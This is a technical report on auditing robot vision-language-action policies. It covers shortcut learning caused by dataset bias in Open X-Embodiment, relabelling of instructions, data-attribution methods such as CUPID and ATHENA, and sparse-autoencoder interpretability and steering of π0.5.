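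Xing and colleagues measured separation, which they call disparity, with the same exponential, but drew the two images in each pair from different sub-datasets. They averaged the exponential over all pairs of sub-datasets and again took the inverse, so a high score means that images from different sub-datasets rarely resemble each other.

Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the collections that developers use to train image models. Even DROID, a later robot dataset designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The exponential exaggerates such gaps. In the example above, a tenfold difference in squared distance became an 8,000-fold difference in score. Disparity was higher than for the image collections only at large $t$, where only close resemblances count. Robot scenes are broadly alike because nearly all are indoor tabletops, but scenes from different laboratories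 are almost never close matches.

The sub-datasets' instructions overlap just as little. Of 182,158 tasks, 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Xing and colleagues also found problems within individual sub-datasets. In one from Berkeley, people moving around changed the background over the hours or weeks of recording, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task.

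### How a table can stand in for an instruction

Suppose two laboratories each supply half of a training set. Laboratory A has a brown table and records only "open the drawer", while Laboratory B has a white table and records only "pick up the can". A policy can match these demonstrations perfectly by using only the table's colour, which makes the colour a shortcut. If someone puts the robot at a brown table and asks for the can, it may reach for a drawer.

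Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link by normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Here $u$ is the task and $v$ is the irrelevant cue, the table's colour. The entropy $H$ measures variety in bits, so two equally common options give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. $I(u,v)$ is the information, in bits, that the colour gives about the task. The result ranges from 0, when task and colour are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. If the two laboratories have no tasks or colours in common, and task and colour are unrelated within each laboratory, the formula reduces to $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of the task and colour entropies within each of the two laboratories.

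| What the two laboratories record | Bits revealed | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| One task and one table colour each, none shared | 1 | 1.0 |
| Four tasks and two table colours each, none shared | 1 | 0.4 |
| One task each plus a third task that both record; one colour each | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The same two tasks in both; one colour each | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the colour still identifies the laboratory, but four tasks remain possible, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them. The shared task in the third row has a similar effect, but only the last row removes the link.

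The normalised figure can also improve when the data has not. If each laboratory in the first row phrased its one instruction in four ways, $C$ would rise to 4 and the figure would fall to 0.5, but the colour would still completely determine the task.

This does not explain why a policy would prefer the colour when the words predict the task equally well. Xing and colleagues point out that in Open X-Embodiment the images differ more between sub-datasets than the instructions do, because laboratories request similar tasks in similar language. They calculate that, in a simple linear model, the first training steps towards using a cue grow in proportion to how far apart two sub-datasets are in that cue. It is a hypothesis that the same holds for networks with billions of weights. *APT* (2026) makes the related argument that, in robot datasets generally, most images occur with only one instruction,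 so the instruction adds little that the policy could not infer from the image.

### Swapping the cameras

Xing and colleagues first tested three existing policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. In a simulator, they instructed the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another sub-dataset. The test does not show which cue caused the failure, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the cues such policies rely on.

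To test the explanation, they built small training sets in the simulator of LIBERO, a benchmark on which policies could score well with memorised movements. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. Each training set had 200 demonstrations per task and two halves, which used different bowl positions and different ranges of camera angle. The test combined the positions from one half with the angles from the other. Human raters watched each run and scored it 1 if the policy clearly used a shortcut, 0.5 if the case was ambiguous and 0 if it used none.

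Xing and colleagues trained two policies from scratch: Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions, and MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion weights. They also fine-tuned π0 from its pretrained weights. When each half had a narrow range of angles far from the other's, all three policies failed every swapped test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together brought some successes for all three. Adding more bowl positions helped the two policies that take instructions, but Diffusion Policy still relied on the shortcut. The researchers had searched for the angles at which each policy switched between the two behaviours, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how often it operates in the full pool.

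More variety can also do harm. Raising the number of camera angles from two to ten, by giving each of ten tasks its own angle, reduced MiniVLA's success in the swapped test to zero. A reviewer who only counted camera angles would have rated the worse dataset higher.

They then used a real arm with two cameras. In 20 demonstrations recorded by the left camera, the robot put a tissue bag on a plate, and in 20 recorded by the right camera, it put a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations and then swapped the cameras.

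| Training data | Shortcut score | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object works like the shared task in the toy example. For the artificial views, an image model redrew every frame as the other camera would have seen it. Xing and colleagues ran ten trials per condition. If that means ten for each of the two swapped pairings, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 trials with neither remedy, 15 with the third object and 11 with the artificial views. The third object clearly helped, but the difference between the two remedies could be chance.

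Another experiment resembles the example of the brown and white tables. The robot learned to handle a banana on a yellow tablecloth, seen from the left, and a watermelon on a bare table, seen from the right. Software then replaced the fruit in the images with the other kind, which reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. Editing images suits an old dataset because the laboratories don't have to record anything again, but Xing and colleagues have not tried it on a million demonstrations.

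### The same data, different policies

A fault in the data does not always become a fault in the policy. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the simulated camera experiment with more policies. With the cameras furthest apart, π0 went for the bowl that matched the camera angle rather than the instruction in 99% of swapped runs, and its successor π0.5 did so in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy trained on the same data, never took this shortcut, but it succeeded in only 10% of swapped runs. When they replaced the image-and-text model inside SmolVLA with an earlier version, the shortcut rate rose to 45%.

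For a reviewer who finds that tasks and camera angles go together in the training data, Gerigk and colleagues offer a test of the policy that needs no robot runs. The reviewer gives the policy a swapped case and records $h$, its internal representation of the coming action. The reviewer then compares $h$ with two averages from the training data, $c_{\text{task}}$ for the cases with the same instruction and $c_{\text{cue}}$ for the cases with the same camera angle:

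$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

A positive $m$ means that the policy treats the case like others from the same camera. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera spacing, ranking by $m$ agreed closely with ranking by the shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Calculating $m$ requires both the weights and the training images, which a full release provides. The reviewer must also already suspect a particular cue.

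A cruder test needs only the model weights. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several VLAs went ahead with the task they had learned in a scene even when the instruction was empty or contradicted their training.

Developers can also act during training. Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts the task from the image alone, and trained the image-processing part of the policy to make the classifier fail. This raised π0's success in swapped runs from 0 to 48%. With π0.5, the policy from one of three training runs still followed the camera about 90% of the time.

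These results also matter to adopters, because the training sets in both studies resemble what an adopter might record for fine-tuning. If the office's staff record every door demonstration in the corridor and every cart demonstration in the lobby, the robot may learn to choose its task by location, whatever data the supplier trained it on.

### Repeated and meaningless instructions

Other faults are in the labels, the written instructions that accompany the demonstrations. Ai2 encountered them while preparing MolmoAct 2, a policy that, unlike MolmoBot, learned mainly from real robots. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found only 104 different instructions for the 39,350 demonstrations in BC-Z, one of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment. Outside Open X-Embodiment, they found labels such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run" in recordings that hobbyists and researchers had uploaded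 for low-cost arms. *SmolVLA* (2025) had already described relabelling such recordings with an image-and-text model.

Fang and colleagues did the same for their whole mixture of seven datasets. They gave an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, the original instruction and 12 frames from each working camera, and asked it for a new instruction of a random length between 5 and 25 words. The number of unique instructions rose from 71,121 to 146,485. A little over half of the increase came from the three Open X-Embodiment datasets in the mixture. BC-Z went from 104 to 9,981 unique instructions, RT-1 from 598 to 16,729, and Bridge from 19,973 to 35,096.

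The totals appear to include some recordings that Ai2 later dropped. For the low-cost arms, the comparison gives 16,205 new labels, stated as 34% of the number of demonstrations, which implies about 48,000 demonstrations. The final dataset has 38,059 demonstrations and 12,818 unique labels.

A count of unique labels measures their variety but not their accuracy. Random lengths alone would make many labels unique, and because the model saw the old instruction, it could repeat an old mistake. Rewording also does not break the link between a scene and a task. If a laboratory phrases its one instruction in four ways, the policy may cope better with unfamiliar phrasing, but it can still infer the task from the table. *LangForce* (2026) recommends recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, so that only the instruction determines which one to do, and notes that recollecting existing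 data on that scale would be expensive.

Ai2 announced on 28 May, in an update to *MolmoAct 2* (2026), that it was publishing every dataset used to train the model, which had come out about three weeks earlier. An outside reviewer can now check this data too, by drawing a few hundred demonstrations and comparing their labels with the videos.

Two other papers from 2026 checked some of the same data. *FineVLA* (2026), which relabelled demonstrations from ten open datasets with human review, lists 104 tasks for BC-Z, 599 for RT-1 and 19,974 for Bridge. Each figure differs from Ai2's by at most one. *SCAP* (2026) describes automatic tests of the movement data for missing gripper positions, sudden jumps, impossible values, and recorded positions that disagree with those computed from the joint angles. The largest exclusions were 2,421 hours without gripper positions and 2,001 hours that the developers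 could not validate. They kept nothing from their copy of Open X-Embodiment. Their method requires gripper positions in a particular form, so a recording they rejected could still be sound for another purpose.

### Late discovery, and the case for closed data

Publishing the data made all of these checks possible, but did not ensure that anyone would run them before training policies on it. Any developer could have counted BC-Z's instructions with a short script. Xing and colleagues published their analysis about two years after the data came out and a year after OpenVLA, too late to change the policies that developers had already trained or the robots that ran them. Later developers could benefit. For MolmoAct 2, Ai2 used only three of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, which together with an older Ai2 dataset made up a tenth of the robot training examples.

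One could argue from this history that open data are a poor choice. Xing and colleagues say that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, two leading policies, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected their own data, deliberately holding some factors fixed while varying others. An adopter who insisted on public training data might then get a policy trained on worse data.

This is plausible as a point about quality, because a single developer can plan its recordings in a way that 34 laboratories, working separately and for other purposes, could not. But outsiders know the replacement datasets only from the developers' own descriptions. They cannot compute the datasets' diversity, count their instructions or check whether the background changes along with the task. Planning does not rule out such accidents, which occurred in the Berkeley recordings even though those came from one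 laboratory.

An outsider who has a trained policy's weights but not its training data can test the policy by swapping cues, but has to guess which ones to swap. With Open X-Embodiment, the outsider can find candidates in the recordings, such as camera angles that occur with only one task.

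## CUPID, a method for tracing a robot's behaviour to its training demonstrations

A reviewer with the training data can look for suspicious patterns in it, such as door handles that are always too low or camera angles that occur with only one task, but finding such a pattern does not show that it caused a particular failure. When the office's robot closes its gripper on air, the reviewer wants to know which demonstrations taught it to reach for that spot. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapts data attribution to robot policies that learn by imitation.

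### Removing one demonstration

The plainest way to measure a demonstration's influence is to remove it, retrain the policy and see what changes. If $D$ is the training set, $\theta(D)$ the weights that training on it produces, and $f$ some measured outcome, then the influence of example $z$ is $f(\theta(D\setminus z)) - f(\theta(D))$. Measuring this for every example in a set of 120 would take 120 retrainings. Influence functions, a technique that began in statistics, estimate the difference from the finished weights alone:

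$$f(\theta(D\setminus z)) - f(\theta(D)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ describes how the loss on example $z$ changes with the weights, and so how hard $z$ pulls on them. When training ends, the pulls of all the examples balance, so removing one shifts the weights slightly. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a shift in the weights, because the same pull moves them further where the loss curves less sharply. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts that shift into a change in the outcome.

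Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$, the height in centimetres at which the gripper closes. Four demonstrations grasped handles at 94, 96, 98 and 112, and the loss on each is the squared difference $(\theta - z)^2$. Training settles on the average, 100. The office's handle is at 108, so the gripper closes 8 centimetres too low, and this shortfall, $f = 108 - \theta$, is the outcome. For the demonstration at 112, the gradient of the loss is $2(100-112) = -24$, the Hessian is 2 and the gradient of $f$ is $-1$:

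$$\tfrac14 \times (-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-24) = 3$$

Removing that demonstration should therefore add 3 centimetres to the shortfall. Retraining on the other three gives a height of 96 centimetres and a shortfall of 12, so the true change is 4. The estimate is low because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change, but here it removes a quarter of the data. With 400 demonstrations and the same loss, the estimate would be within about a quarter of one per cent of the true change. Neural networks introduce other errors that more data does not fix.

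### From single actions to whole runs

For a robot, the outcome that matters is usually success at the task, but the training loss only compares single actions with the demonstrator's. Opening a door takes a long chain of actions, each of which changes what the cameras see next, so a small error near the start can be harmless or make the whole attempt fail. The reviewer also cannot compute $\nabla f$ directly when $f$ is the success rate, because success depends on things like the friction of the handle, for which the reviewer has no formula.

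Agia and colleagues start from a quantity that the network does provide, the probability it gives to an action. Take one step $x$ of a demonstration and one step $y$ of a rollout, which is a run of the trained policy. The action influence $\psi(y,x)$ is the rate at which the log-probability of the robot's action at $y$ would rise if training gave more weight to $x$. CUPID adds these up and weights them by how each rollout ended:

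$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_j)}{T_j}\sum_{y\in\tau_j}\sum_{x\in\xi}\psi(y,x)$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstration, $\tau_j$ is one of $m$ rollouts, $T_j$ is its number of steps, and $R$ is $+1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and badly if it did the same for failed ones. With one success and one failure, a demonstration whose influence per step is 1 on the success and 3 on the failure gets $(1-3)/2=-1$, and the policy would probably do better without it.

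The weighting is derived from the probability of a whole rollout, which is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the physical world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The physical terms then drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights, so physics affects the result only through the recorded outcomes. Reinforcement learning has long used the same method.

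The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, with a well-behaved Hessian, but in practice Agia and colleagues had to approximate at almost every step. A network with 24 million weights has a Hessian with over 500 trillion entries, so they compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and built an approximate Hessian from those. They also tested the method on diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into movements and give no direct probability for an action. When they used the training loss in place of that probability, the demonstration steps with the highest scores rarely resembled the rollout steps they were scored against. They switched to the size of the network's raw output, which had tracked the effect of removing examples better in earlier work on image generators.

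### A white background and a weighted box

The experiment closest to an audit had a Franka arm pull a target book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, the right move was a horizontal pull. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically so that the upper book did not fall. Agia and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Target book | Background | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
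| 60 | Alone | White | Horizontal |
| 20 | Under another book | White | Vertical |
| 40 | Under another book | Dark | Vertical |

Every demonstration was correct, and the two pulls were equally common, but three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 runs. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of the white background. After the researchers filtered the data by these scores and retrained the policy, the robot succeeded in 21 of 25 runs.

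A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in failed runs from those in successful ones. It seems to have wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause, which was present whenever the robot failed in this way. An investigator comparing photographs of failed and successful runs could easily make the same mistake.

This is good evidence that the scores can identify a shortcut, although the researchers had planted it and knew what to look for. CUPID ranks the demonstrations, but someone still has to examine the lowest-ranked ones to find what they have in common, which is easy with 120 recordings in three known groups.

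In another experiment, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. In eighty demonstrations it slid the bin, and in forty it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which was not visible on any camera, so that sliding no longer worked. The policy still slid the bin in every run, and always failed. Based only on these failures, CUPID favoured the pick-and-place demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Two methods that favour smooth, consistent demonstrations kept too many of the sliding ones, and their policies kept sliding the bin.

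The sliding demonstrations scored badly because the bin had changed, not because they were flawed. CUPID ranks demonstrations whatever the cause of a failure. If the office robot had failed because a technician remounted its wrist camera, CUPID would still have given the engineer a list of suspect door demonstrations.

The remaining experiments were mostly about data of mixed quality. On a rope-tying task, CUPID raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and adding new ones. In simulation, people's ratings of the demonstrations were a poor predictor of which ones helped. On one task about 15% of the data was enough, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The rankings stabilised after 25 to 50 rollouts on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest.

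### Avoiding the rollouts

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score demonstrations without runs on a real robot, which are expensive. It uses datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the list of examples in its training set. In the basic version, the researcher trains many policies on random subsets of the data, records how well each one does, and fits a linear regression with one coefficient per example. The sum of the coefficients for any other subset predicts how a policy trained on it would perform.

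Since training many large policies takes too much computation, DataMIL has a second version that differentiates through a training run to find how the result would change if each example counted for slightly more or less. This avoids the inverse Hessian but requires an outcome with a gradient, so Dass and colleagues replaced success with the policy's error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. On the one simulated task where they compared the two outcomes, using error instead of success led to only slightly worse policies. Training on the 10% of the data that DataMIL chose for that task gave seven times the success rate of training on all of it.

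Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL did 10% better than the best competing method. It also chose useful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment for real tasks, including one on a robot that is not in that dataset. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples tended to look alike, often showing the same robot or coming from the same sub-dataset. Dass and colleagues suggest that they differ in their actions, since similar scenes can involve very different movements. If so, a reviewer will not spot the harmful demonstrations by browsing the images.

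DataMIL is less suited to explaining a failure. It measures which data bring the policy closer to a few good demonstrations, so a reviewer cannot use it to examine the run in which the gripper missed. Single steps also get noisy scores because training uses each one only a few times, so the researchers had to score longer segments or whole recordings. The method takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data.

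### Billions of weights and many tasks

CUPID needs closer to the computation of a single training run, but this still grows quickly with the size of the network. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) applied the same kind of score to π0, which has 3.3 billion weights, after fine-tuning it on 50 simulated tasks at once. They estimated that the existing procedure would take about 8,050 GPU-hours, whereas theirs took about 26.

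Most of the saving comes from the structure of the network. In a typical layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, one from the layer's input and the other from the error that training passes back. ATHENA compresses the two lists before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. It then approximates the Hessian by its few most important directions. Xu and colleagues judged the faster scores by how well the retrained policies performed. That test does not show how closely the faster scores match the slower ones for any given demonstration.

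The policy retrained on half of the 2,500 demonstrations matched the one trained on all of them in ordinary simulated scenes (43.4% success for both) and did slightly better in randomised scenes (17.3% against 15.4%). On six real-robot tasks, a policy trained on the best-scoring two-thirds succeeded in 68% of 150 trials, against 60% with all the data, a difference that could be chance. A policy trained on a random two-thirds succeeded in only 50%, so the choice of demonstrations clearly mattered.

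ATHENA also provided a second example of a shortcut. A robot had to move a box under a shelf, dragging it if the way was clear and lifting it across if there was an obstacle. Half of the demonstrations had a dark tablecloth, some clutter and no obstacle, and in these the robot dragged the box. The policy learned to associate the tablecloth and clutter with dragging, so it ran the box into obstacles. Curating the data gave more weight to a small group of demonstrations with both clutter and an obstacle, and the success rate rose from 52% to 74%.

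Scores from different tasks were not comparable. When Xu and colleagues sorted all the real-robot demonstrations by a single score and kept two-thirds, they retained 115 of the 120 for picking up fruit but only 13 of the 120 for stacking bowls. A reviewer who sorted a mixed dataset by raw score might therefore just be sorting it by task. Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by ranking each demonstration separately for its effect on its own task and on the others, then combining the two ranks.

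### Demonstrations that resemble each other

All of these scores assess demonstrations one at a time, which can mislead when many are alike. If fifty near-identical recordings caused the robot to grasp too low, each may get a small score because removing it leaves the other forty-nine. Adding up the scores does not necessarily help. In the one-weight example, the formula predicts that removing the demonstrations at 94 and 96 would reduce the shortfall by 1.5 and 1 centimetres respectively, or 2.5 in total. Retraining without both gives a height of 105, which reduces the shortfall by 5 centimetres.

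*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is choosing simulated demonstrations to train on alongside real ones. CUPID adds up a demonstration's effects on all the rollouts, whereas TUCO keeps them separate. Suppose demonstrations A and B each have an effect of 3 on the first of three successful runs and none on the others, while C has an effect of 2 on the second run. CUPID would choose A and B, even though both support the same run. After choosing A, TUCO can prefer C, because C supports a run that A does not.

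For each of three real-robot tasks, Zhu and colleagues had ten recorded successes and a pool of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. They trained policies on the ten real recordings plus various selections from the pool, and tested each policy 40 times per task.

| Simulated demonstrations added | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 35% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40% | 20% | 25.8% |
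| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by DataMIL (adapted) | 22.5% | 65% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75% | 65% | 80% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75% | 100% | 85.8% |

The gap between random and deliberate selection is far too large to be luck. TUCO's lead over CUPID is less certain, since it is only three or four trials out of 40 on Peg and StackCube. For an auditor of simulation-trained policies, it is striking how much the results depend on which simulated demonstrations are used for training, even though they all come from the same pool.

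TUCO's table of effects, with a row for every run and a column for every demonstration, is also closer to what an investigator needs than a single average. However, Zhu and colleagues scored only successful real-world runs, so they traced no real-world failure to its source.

### Using the scores in an investigation

Agia's Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents CUPID as a way to diagnose failures after deployment. So far the evidence comes almost entirely from data selection, where the test is whether a policy improves after retraining. That test is easier to meet because, as Agia and colleagues point out, selection only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer rollouts than estimating each influence precisely. A safety engineer who wants to name twenty recordings in an incident report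 needs the scores for those recordings to be right, and may have only one failed run to work from.

To investigate the missed handle, the engineer could compute the action influences for that run, without weighting them by outcome, and look at the demonstrations that most increased the likelihood of the final reach. If most of them show handles at about 95 centimetres, that supports the idea that the policy learned to reach too low. The engineer could then retrain without those demonstrations, or with some higher handles added, and see whether the reach changes. None of the experiments on the four methods applied this procedure to an accident or fault involving a robot in use.

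The engineer would need the weights, the loss function, the training demonstrations and a recording of what the robot sensed and did at each step of the run. Even then, the scores can't show whether the published data are the data the developer used. The formula gives a score to any demonstration, including one the policy never saw, and CUPID relies on this to choose new data. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a demonstration was in the training set, and a demonstration that the developer withheld gets no score.

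Scale is a further obstacle, since ATHENA's 50 simulated tasks had 2,500 demonstrations in total and MolmoBot's dataset has 1.7 million. ATHENA also covers only fine-tuning, so it could not trace a habit that a policy picked up in earlier training. An adopter who fine-tuned an open model on a few hundred of its own recordings could score those recordings, but not the original model's training data unless the developer had released them. Without those data, the adopter would have to test the original model's behaviour or examine the network's internal features.

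## π0.5, open weights without the training data

Attribution methods such as CUPID need the demonstrations that a policy learned from. Physical Intelligence has made the weights of π0 and π0.5 free to download but keeps most of those demonstrations private. An adopter can run these policies, retrain them and study their internal workings, but can't inspect most of the data they learned from.

### What the company released and what it kept

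*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA made of two connected networks: a pretrained image-and-text model and an action expert, which produces continuous movements. Physical Intelligence (2025) published π0's weights on 4 February, with code for running and fine-tuning the policy. It also released versions already fine-tuned for common research robots, including π0-DROID for the type of Franka arm in the DROID dataset. Its repository, *openpi*, now also holds π0.5. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms lists the repository's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

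π0 learned from Open X-Embodiment, which anyone can download, and from seven of the company's own robot platforms. The repository puts the robot data behind its base models at more than 10,000 hours. *Household Help*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes π0's 10,000 hours as proprietary. In its announcement, the company neither offers these recordings nor explains why it kept them, though it hopes that the release will lead to "public sharing of larger and more exciting datasets".

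Other developers release more. In *A1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a "fully transparent" VLA that others should be able to "reproduce, audit, and extend". They trained it on six public datasets and 15,951 demonstrations of their own. Their list of items for release includes the weights, code and data-processing scripts, but not their own demonstrations.

| Policy | Weights | Training code | Training data | Generator |
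|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 | Public | Public | Company's own recordings withheld | None (real robots) |
| OpenVLA | Public | Public | Public | None (real robots) |
| A1 | Promised | Promised | Public datasets, plus 15,951 demonstrations not listed for release | None (real robots) |
| MolmoBot | Public | Public | Public | Public |

All four developers call their work open. For someone who only wants to run a robot, the differences hardly matter.

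### Testing and fine-tuning

The office's engineer could install π0.5 on a robot and count how often the robot opens the building's doors. Physical Intelligence warned that it had developed π0 for its own robots and that the policy "may or may not work for you". In the company's experiments, 1 to 20 hours of new recordings were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks.

Outside researchers have fine-tuned the open weights for their own work. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as discrete symbols. It could do useful work on their UR5 arm only after they fine-tuned it with 75 demonstrations for one task and 120 for another. For *MolmoB0T*, Ai2 and its partners fine-tuned π0.5 on MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations, raising its average success rate in their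 simulated tests from 10% to 36%.

### From activations to readable features

With the weights, a reviewer can also inspect the network's internal computations as it runs. Each layer turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. In π0.5, each list has 2,048 numbers in the image-and-text model and 1,024 in the action expert. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because networks represent many different things with different combinations of the same numbers.

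A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that a feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as "gripper closing". Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, applied the technique to OpenVLA and π0.5 in these steps:

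1. Run the policy many times and save the activations $h$ at one layer. They used 50 runs of each task in the LIBERO benchmark.
2. Train the SAE to compress and rebuild the activations:
$$z=\text{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$
Training makes $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small. TopK keeps only the largest entries of $z$, here 64 on average, and sets the others to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature.
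3. Put the rebuilt $\hat h$ in place of $h$ while the policy runs, and check that the robot still succeeds.
4. Find the moments when the arm's path changes direction, such as a grasp or a release, and rank the features by how distinctly they change at those moments.
5. Multiply one feature $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ and see whether the movement changes. If $d_i$ is the column of $W_d$ that belongs to the feature, the new activations are
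$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$
6. Do the same to randomly chosen features, to see whether the ranking picked out anything special.

If a feature has strength 4, then $\alpha=0$ removes it by subtracting $4d_i$, and $\alpha=1.5$ strengthens it by adding $2d_i$. The rest of $h$ doesn't change, including what the SAE didn't capture.

The office's engineer could look for a feature that activates whenever a door handle is in view. If the feature stayed near zero during the missed grasp, the policy may not have detected the handle. If the feature was active but removing it didn't change the reach, the reach probably depended on something else.

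Naming the features is laborious. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tries to reduce this work by labelling a sample of features by hand and training a classifier to sort the rest, using statistics such as how often each feature becomes active and for how long.

### What happened when researchers altered the features

Häon and colleagues published the first such steering study of large robot policies in 2025. They used individual neurons instead of an SAE. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running result, and the researchers could look up which words that list made more likely. For one neuron in the image-and-text model beneath π0, those words included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers grouped neurons whose words related to speed or height, then held them at a fixed level while the policy ran.

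In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% further per measurement, on average, with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. On the real UR5, the "low" neurons gave the lowest lifts and the "slow" neurons the smallest steps over ten runs each, while editing the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results much like those with no edit. The speed result is also limited because the researchers computed what the edited policy would do at each step but had the robot carry out only the unedited movements, so the arm never performed a whole task slowly.

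In later experiments on complete runs, Jin and colleagues strengthened one feature in π0.5's action expert by half, and the robot lifted a simulated bowl 6.1 cm higher. A different feature added 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 runs. However, one of the two features came from the randomly chosen comparison group, so finding it did not require the ranking.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares SAEs with a version in which each feature has three numbers instead of one. The three-number features suit quantities such as the gripper's position, which an SAE tends to split among several features. In 60 real trials, researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and altered the features of the object's name so that the robot would choose another object. The robot delivered the other object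 56 times with the three-number features and 45 times with SAE features. On some other measures, the SAEs did better.

The negative findings matter at least as much to an auditor. When Jin and colleagues removed single features from π0.5's image-and-text model, success never fell by more than three percentage points on average. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature reduced success from 96% to nearly zero. A reviewer learns little about a feature's meaning from either result. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs and found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of combinations of concept and task. They suggest that several features carry the same concept.

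An SAE can also look accurate and still lose information the robot needs. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 91% of the variation in the activations. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, success fell from 68% to zero or almost zero at three of the four layers tested, and to 35% at the other. π0.5 tolerated the same replacement well. On a real arm, the team kept its edits within a narrow range, because a badly chosen factor could cause large movements near people.

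Grant and colleagues went beyond single features by recording the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserting them when the robot was given a different scene and instruction. Across 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. In 50 trials with a real UR10e arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the old position every time.

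They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But at every step they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which come just before the movement output, so a replay of the old movement is roughly what one would expect. Without this overwriting, the real arm did go to the moved object. The experiment shows where the movement is encoded, but it is weaker evidence that π0.5's movements normally don't depend on where objects are.

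In one of their simplest tests, which did not involve the model's internals, they told π0.5 *not* to do the task in front of it, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Any adopter could repeat this test in an afternoon, and a safety engineer would probably want to know the result before looking at any features.

### What the weights cannot tell a reviewer

Häon and colleagues avoided SAEs partly because they need a lot of data, and public robot recordings are unlikely to cover everything a policy has learned. That gap in coverage limits any inspection of π0.5. If the policy learned a behavior from a situation found only in the private recordings, a reviewer may never give the network an input that activates the relevant feature.

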